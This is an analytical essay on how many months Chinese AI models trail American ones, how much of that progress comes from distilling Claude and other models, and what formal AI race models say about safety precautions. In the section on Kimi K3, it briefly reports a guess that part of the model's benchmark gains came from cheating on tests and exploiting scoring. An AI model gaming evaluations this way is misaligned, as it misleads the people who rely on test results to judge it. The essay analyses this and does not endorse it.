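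Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, so this only approximates a comparison between China and the United States. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Epoch AI put the corresponding difference in score at 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so using the time between their releases to measure the lag would double the estimate.

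Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests. AISI found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models may in future fall up to nine months behind, the longest gap among recent figures. Ahmed cited export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

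| Source | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily | Judgement | 2–3 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, task length | 4.4 |
| AISI, in Clark | Open and closed models, narrow cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4–5.3; 6.1 on trend lines |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
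| Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, own tests | 8 |
| Ahmed | Warning about the future | Up to 9 |

CAISI's eight-month estimate partly reflects its choice of model. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 was also more than eight months behind in April 2026, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher and was five to six months behind. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which makes the lag six months.

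Together, these figures suggest a backward lag of about five to seven months in mid-2026. The shorter estimates come mainly from tests that are mostly coding, or from judgement.

### Tuning to the tests

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to succeed, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores closely enough to rule out a faulty set-up. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because each side used different tests.

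| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in well-known software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

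PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are not public, so developers could not have trained on them. A developer can raise its score on a public test without cheating, by training on many similar problems, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. Such training cannot explain the whole pattern, because the hacking challenges are public and DeepSeek did worst on them. Those challenges are also hard, whereas both models get nearly everything right in school mathematics, which is too easy to show a difference between them.

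GLM-5.2 shows the same discrepancy. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

In the 35 results Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 were for vision or agent tasks, and that none were for cybersecurity, biology or handling very long texts. Moonshot also ran every test at maximum effort, and Mowshowitz says this typically meant using far more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. American developers also choose tests that favor their own models, so a fair comparison needs an outside tester.

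### Beyond coding

Kimi K3's weaknesses are clearest on long or unfamiliar tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

In a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked the model to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. It did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

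Office work may be harder still. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95 per cent of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8 per cent. Tencent's Hy4 Preview was the best Chinese model with 1.6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored zero. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, an American model, also scored only 0.8 per cent. A pass mark this high exaggerates differences, because a model that usually meets 90 per cent of the criteria gets the same zero as one that meets none.

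Chinese models are ahead on some tests. Mowshowitz reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgement in computational biology. It also came first by a wide margin on a legal benchmark that gave credit only for answers meeting every criterion, though its lead shrank to one percentage point when answers got credit for each criterion they met.

Chinese models do better on price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests. Customers who do not need the best model may not care that DeepSeek is eight months behind.

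### Models that nobody outside has seen

These estimates all count from a model's release date, but its developer can use it earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February. The model had no ECI score, so scaling01 used Anthropic's figures to estimate a score of 161. On the Chinese trend line, a Chinese model would match that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On the steeper trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, it would happen in late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement. Counting from February adds about six weeks to each figure.

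scaling01 also suspected that in July American companies were holding back finished models far stronger than Kimi K3. The first major release afterwards did not bear this out. Claude Opus 5 came out eight days after Kimi K3 and scored 161.6 on the ECI, slightly less than Fable 5. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too. American companies probably hold theirs back for longer, because they test more thoroughly before release, which by scaling01's estimate could add another month to the true lag.

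### What a month is worth

Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A seven-month lag therefore equals about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one.

The pace matters even more for the length of task that a model can complete, because that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, based mostly on software tasks. At that rate, a lag of 7.2 months is two doublings, or a factor of four, so if the best American model can complete 16-hour tasks,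 the best Chinese one can complete four-hour tasks. If the doubling time were 7.2 months, the same lag would mean only a factor of two.

Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3. He thinks it is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now". At METR's pace, even Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months means that American models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long as Chinese models can, and Ahmed's figure of nine months would mean tasks 5.7 times as long.

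## How much of China's progress comes from copying

In mid-2026 Chinese models were about five to seven months behind American ones. Measuring how much copying contributed requires estimating how long that lag would have been if Chinese developers had never been able to query an American model. If it would have been eight months, they gained only a few months at most from distillation. If it would have been two years, China's position depends on access that American companies could in principle withdraw.

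The share of a model's training data that came from Claude or GPT does not show how much of its progress depends on copying, because a developer without access to those models would look for substitutes. It could pay experts to write examples, use its own older models as teachers, or put more chips into reinforcement learning. Losing access would delay the developer by the extra time these substitutes take.

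### What else comes from America

American inputs to Chinese models include chips as well as queries to American models. Smuggled chips alone may provide a third of China's AI compute. A developer cut off from Claude would still have American chips, so its results still would not measure purely homegrown capability.

Researchers who return to China from American institutions may bring valuable experience, but there is little public evidence of how much it adds. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

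The same is true of purchased training environments, the simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. The American companies Scale AI and Mechanize sell these environments and training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the equivalent Chinese industry as underdeveloped and suggests that Chinese developers use American models to fill the gap.

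Chinese engineers also use American models as research tools. Anthropic says Alibaba, for example, consulted Claude about model design. This isn't distillation, but it would also end if they lost access to the models.

Even if Chinese developers could no longer copy American models, they would still learn from American announcements what is possible and which goals are worth pursuing. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

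### The main reason, or one of several

The American official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed gave no figures. CNAS makes the fullest public case for distillation's importance. It argues mainly that Chinese AI companies compete in one of the country's most cutthroat markets and would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

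Moonshot's querying of Claude is good evidence that distillation helps, but weak evidence of how much. Querying Claude is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would take the developer's private data and hundreds of millions of dollars.

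The White House's own memo of April 2026 is in tension with the official's claim. It says that distilled models do not match the original's full performance and only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). If the memo is right, part of the narrowing attributed to distillation did not happen. Lebovic thinks the memo is out of date and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

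Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, agrees in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic has reason to worry, and he thinks data on the scale MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model. But he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. He sees it largely as a way of renting compute. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips can have Claude generate and clean its data instead, and getting round an access ban, he says, is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point to Reuters, according to AsiaOne, saying that a team pays once for an expensive answer and can reuse it in training.

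Others put more weight on Chinese engineering. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain how Chinese developers had built world-class models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, tried Kimi K3 and did not think distillation could explain away its performance. Moonshot credits its own innovations, and claims that changes to the model's design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Even if that is right, Claude could still have contributed, because Moonshot counts refined training data among those changes.

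One tester found that Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. Another found that, like Claude, it gave a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the question concerned investing in Anthropic. These habits suggest that K3's training data included Claude's answers, though some could have come from text on the public internet. They don't show how much K3 gained from those answers.

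The independent researcher Gavin Leech has tried to put numbers on it. In a breakdown that Mowshowitz reproduces, Leech guessed at the sources of Kimi K3's "outsized benchmark gains":

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning to benchmarks | 25% |
| Training on popular uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and exploiting the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
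| Real gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovations that Western frontier models lacked | 10% |

The 15 per cent is a share of one model's strong test results, not of China's progress. Leech attributed almost two thirds of those results to things that may not help users much. Of the 15 points, Leech assigned only 3 to imitating Claude's answers. Another 5 came from having frontier models grade Moonshot's own synthetic data, and 7 from having them pick the best of several answers by Moonshot's model. If that is roughly right, Claude helped Moonshot more by judging its data and answers than by providing answers to imitate.

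### What students learn

Early experiments suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, but they hardly improved on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, except on tasks that their training data specifically covered. Starting from a stronger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

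Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model and selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of the chosen 1,000 raised the score only from 15 to 16.

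Qwen had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pre-training. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model the subject, but they were enough to train Qwen to use what it had learned. The two findings are compatible because distillation works best when the student model already has most of the underlying knowledge, and Chinese developers have had strong base models of their own since at least 2024.

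How much a student model can copy also depends on its size. Epoch AI compares Qwen models of different sizes that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while the students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9 per cent. On graduate science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and the same students scored 62.1, 49.1 and 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. This limit hardly affects Kimi K3, which Mowshowitz estimates is at least as large as most plausible guesses for Claude Opus.

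Reinforcement learning is a more serious limit on how much frontier developers can gain from copying. Lambert explains that a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another company's model cannot write them, and generating them takes most of the compute. CNAS points out that another company's model could still grade the attempts. But grading during a large training run needs a fast, steady connection, and Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek managed this through so many scattered accounts. A developer can more easily use the other model to grade data before training.

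Distillation does not set a fixed limit on how capable the student model can become. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once better than the larger Opus, and Lambert believes that good distillation from versions of Opus was much of the reason.

### How much text the companies obtained

Anthropic counts exchanges, but training data is measured in tokens, so converting between them depends on the length of an exchange. If the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens each, the total would be about 58 billion tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding agents and would make the total 288 to 720 billion.

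| Anthropic's count | At 2,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February (16.55 million) | 33 billion | 166 billion | 414 billion |
| Alibaba, June (28.8 million) | 58 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |
| All companies, to September (206 million) | 412 billion | 2.1 trillion | 5.2 trillion |

Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so 58 billion would be about 0.3 per cent of that. But 58 billion is large compared with the amount of data used for later training. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, about a ninth as many. The Allen Institute's fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and Lambert considers ten times that amount a reasonable next step.

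The highest figures in the table are misleading. An agent usually resends the whole history of its task with each request, so a count of tokens per exchange includes the same text many times. Developers also discard weak answers, and when Claude grades or cleans data, thousands of tokens may yield only a few worth training on. Even after heavy filtering, the larger campaigns would have supplied enough data for a substantial fine-tuning set.

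More data does not bring proportionally more ability. *s1* got striking results by training Qwen2.5 on 1,000 examples, but Lambert expected the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4 model. Qwen2.5 had not been trained to reason at length, so a few examples made a big difference. By 2026 DeepSeek had been building reasoning models for over a year, so its models had much less to learn from a small set of Claude's answers.

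### Abilities that nobody could query

American companies have sometimes withheld a model, or one of its abilities, from competitors. If Chinese progress came mainly from distillation, Chinese developers should have taken longer to match what was withheld than what they could query freely.

Hidden reasoning was the first such case. OpenAI never showed users the full reasoning of o1, yet DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1's preview. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the API into revealing the hidden text. But the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to produce R1-Zero did not require that text.

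Later evidence is harder to interpret. Google at first displayed Gemini's reasoning and then hid it. Chinese models mostly took six to nine months to match the American records set during 2025, longer than R1 had taken. Hiding the reasoning may have contributed to the delay. However, American companies were also spending far more on reinforcement learning by then, and R1's own reasoning was public, so any developer could train a model on that instead.

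Moonshot is accused of building Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, which launched only weeks earlier. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable "went public on July 1" and K3 followed on 15 July. scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches, probably because that count includes the three weeks or so when the American government barred foreigners from using Fable. Either interval is too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights on Fable's answers, but long enough for some late fine-tuning. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

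Claude Mythos is the best test so far of how much China's progress comes from copying. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and has done the same with its successor, Mythos 5. The public could use Fable 5 from June, but its safeguards blocked many cybersecurity requests. Kimi K3, which appeared in July, was good at ordinary coding but far behind on hacking. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that this weakness, and a similar one in mathematics, could be a sign of distillation. One tester Mowshowitz quotes wondered whether Chinese developers struggle to distil hacking skills because American models refuse to demonstrate them.

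That explanation fits hacking better than mathematics, since American models answer mathematics questions freely. CNAS gives another reason to be cautious about such patterns. Chinese models do better on practical coding than on abstract puzzles, but this might be either because coding is easier to distil or because companies with few chips concentrate on what sells.

On 8 December Britain's AI Security Institute announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on one set of hacking tests, which involved attacking simulated corporate networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). That was six months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and eight after it announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI puts China's average lag across all abilities since 2023 at seven months. Chinese developers therefore do not seem to have needed extra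 time to match a model they could not freely query.

Chinese developers may even have been quick to catch up. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A Chinese developer that stayed seven months behind the trend would have needed about 14 months to match it on that skill. The comparison is loose because attacking a network involves more than exploiting flaws.

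An earlier report of parity, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), relays a *Wall Street Journal* story in which researchers found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios in June. This result is less impressive because Ho found it unclear whether Mythos had a practical advantage in finding bugs, as opposed to exploiting them.

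The Mythos test also has a weakness, because a model that is good at coding tends to be good at hacking. Moonshot could have learned coding partly from Fable or Opus and then developed the hacking skills itself. The case suggests that blocking one dangerous ability does not keep it out of Chinese models for long, but it cannot show how those models would have done without American models to learn from.

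### From savings to months

Epoch AI thinks the evidence weakly suggests that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold. In one of its examples, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation in that case. It doubts that the general saving is as much as tenfold, which is what a typical Chinese developer would need to make up for its chip shortage. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

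Suppose that distillation divides the compute needed for a given level of ability by *k*. Without it, a developer would have to wait until better methods and additional chips had made up the difference. If these multiply its effective compute by *g* each year, the delay in months is

t = 12 · ln k / ln g

Amodei guesses that costs fall fourfold a year, which gives *g* = 4 for better methods alone. If the developer also doubles its compute every year, *g* is 8.

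| Saving from distillation (*k*) | Delay if *g* = 4 | Delay if *g* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 9.5 months | 6.3 months |

The relevant *k* is the saving over the best substitute, and this must be smaller than the saving over having no teacher. A net saving of 1.5 to 3 times seems reasonable for a developer whose compute is growing, and losing it would mean a delay of about two to six months. Without copying, the lag in mid-2026 would then have been between seven and 13 months instead of five to seven. By the same formula, losing a third of its compute, roughly the share of smuggled chips in China's total, would delay a developer as much as losing a 1.5-fold saving.

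If the upper end of this range is correct, distillation is cutting the lag almost in half, from 13 months to seven, and the American official is close to right. R1-Zero and the Mythos case point towards the lower end. A cutoff would also set Chinese companies back less at first than the estimate implies, because they would keep the answers they had already collected and, as CNAS notes, can distil from one another's models.

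## What copying does to a race

Without access to American models, Chinese developers would probably be two to six months further behind. The effect of those months on safety depends on how developers behave when a rival is close. According to Premise 4, a short lead makes both sides move faster and take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, and most later work on modeling AI races refers back to it.

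### The model

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

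Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which leaves it with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. That is also its expected payoff, since its own success is worth 1. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

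s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ / e)

With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. At that level, the follower would get 0.1 whether it conceded (0.5 × 0.2) or undercut the leader (0.5 − 0.4). If copying halves the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent.

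The same formula gives the risk of disaster for other gaps and levels of enmity:

| Gap Δ | e = 0.4 | e = 0.8 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |

Copying does no harm here as long as the gap is at least as large as the enmity, *e*. When the gap is smaller than *e*, only the ratio of the gap to *e* matters, so halving the enmity would exactly offset halving the gap.

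### From gaps to months

A gap of 1 means the follower would have to abandon every precaution just to draw level with a leader who takes them all. The model's gap is therefore the lead divided by the time that full precautions take.

Suppose that full precautions would delay a developer by 12 months. A six-month lead, about what American developers have now, is a gap of 0.5. With enmity at 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.625. Without copying, the lead might be ten months, which is enough for full safety. But if full precautions take only six months, a lead of 4.8 months is enough, so copying makes no difference at today's six-month lead. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take for a frontier AI system, so nobody can use the race model to work out how much harm copying does now.

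The Chinese developer may not be the leader's closest rival, either. Kimi K3, for example, came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind models from two American companies. With more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues count only the gap between the top two. If every team disliked every other equally, a third-placed team could copy freely without affecting the leader's precautions, as long as it stayed third.

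Enmity is probably greater between countries than between American companies, though. If enmity differs, the leader has to keep *s* below Δ/*e* for each rival separately. That limit is 0.5 for an American rival with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2, and also for a Chinese rival with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8. Halving the Chinese gap would then cut the leader's safety level to 0.25. If the American rival's enmity were 0.4, however, the limit would already be 0.25, and Chinese copying would not lower it further. The two kinds of rival also differ in that a single law can bind all the American companies, as Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk.

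### Does safety cost speed?

The result depends on precautions slowing a team down, but some precautions speed it up. Training on human preferences began partly as a way to make models do what people want, and it made chatbots usable. A company that wants to sell an agent to banks has to stop it from deleting files, whatever its rivals are doing. If all safety work were like this, the size of the lead would not matter.

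Other precautions, such as long testing before release, do take time. They can also reduce risk less than expected, because developers may go faster when the technology is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three competing laboratories that start with 5 per cent of their compute devoted to safety and 50 per cent to capability research. When a rule raises the safety share to 25 per cent, the laboratories raise the research share to 75 per cent by taking compute away from serving customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

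### A follower that can only copy

In the derivation, the leader takes fewer precautions only because the follower could win by dropping its own. A pure imitator could not win this way, because even if it skips its safety tests, it can only reproduce what the leader has already built. The leader could then choose full safety however small the gap.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a related reason to worry less about imitators. In its model, disaster strikes when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. An imitator adds nothing to that risk, however close behind it is, and has nothing new to copy once the leader stops. This supports the argument in *America First* that the United States could slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own companies. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that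 the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it, so their model leaves out the harm that a copy with weak safeguards could do.

If Chinese developers would be seven to 13 months behind without copying, they have considerable capability of their own. If American developers stopped for two years, Chinese developers would probably catch up within months, partly by training on American outputs, and then continue on their own, perhaps more slowly. Copying would help them reach the frontier sooner, but they would need their own capability to move beyond it.

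### The reward for going first

Copying also reduces what the leader gains by improving its models. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that competitive markets invest too little in invention, partly because inventors cannot stop others from using what they discover. Suppose an improved model earns its developer an extra $200 million a month until a rival matches it. The improvement is worth $2.4 billion with a 12-month lead and $800 million with a four-month lead. If it costs $1 billion to develop, it is profitable only with the longer lead.

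*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly competition reduces a model's value. If rivals keep pace with the frontier, an unchanged model loses market share at a rate that would leave it with about 6 per cent of its original share after a year. The paper also finds that companies invest too little in capability, because a small improvement is worth 17 per cent more to society than to the company that makes it. That fits Arrow's argument, but the calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it omits how they respond to one another, which is a large part of a race.

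Such rapid erosion could equally push companies to spend more, since one that stops improving its models soon has little to sell. So far there is no sign that copying has discouraged American investment. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. Some of the American money goes to serving customers rather than developing new models. But OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about 50 times as much as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which is evidence that customers still pay for a lead of a few months.

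Gan shows why the completeness of copying matters. A laboratory in this model accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the risk added up over time, by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* the monthly discount rate. The parameter κ measures how much a month's head start helps in the contest for commercial leadership, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, the laboratories would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the second term, which represents the contest.

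If every laboratory published every finding immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each laboratory's research would move all of them forward together, so each would take account of the whole risk and slow to the pace of the common rule. Getting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything would take them 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison is more informative than either figure.

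Copying between China and the United States falls far short of this ideal because it takes months and American developers keep much of their research private, so a lead is still worth having. In Gan's model, a 12-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5, and a six-month head start by about 1.6.

Copying can also intensify the race by adding a competitor. In the same simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that more competitors shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed, and that above a certain number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so it does not show how a Chinese company that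 copies American laboratories would affect them.

### Knowing how close the rival is

A company that uses a rival's model every day learns how good it is. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can be dangerous. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and compared three situations. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

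| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that might already be well ahead has less reason to cut precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, but it wins only if the other team is weak too. When both capabilities are known, even a strong leader cuts precautions if a rival is close behind. However, knowing both can be safer than knowing only one's own if the teams are less hostile to each other and the range of capabilities is narrower.

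Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version the team with the higher score, *k* = *c* − *s*, only has a better chance of winning:

P(team 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is very large, the higher score almost always wins and the leader's safety level is again min(1, Δ/*e*). When *m* is small, cutting precautions hardly improves a team's chances of winning, so both teams stay careful. In one of their examples, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. They expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology builds on an existing one. Language models seem to fit that description, since they improve fairly steadily as spending rises.

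Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both countries deployed powerful systems. Each side then gains less from its own care, because the other side can still cause a disaster. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.8, teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, choose a safety level 40 per cent lower than when only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

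The danger of information partly reflects an assumption that teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster, λ, which in the simplest case is constant whenever the leading firm is too far ahead:

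- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.
- Between these values, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In these conditions, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

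In the cautious equilibrium, a follower always races to catch up, while the leader may pause to wait for it. So a rival closing the gap doesn't prove that cooperation has failed. Information helps sustain this caution because each firm can see when the other speeds up and respond. The longer a firm can hide a model before deploying it, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating, and the harder it is to keep to a safe pace.

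### When falling behind is the danger

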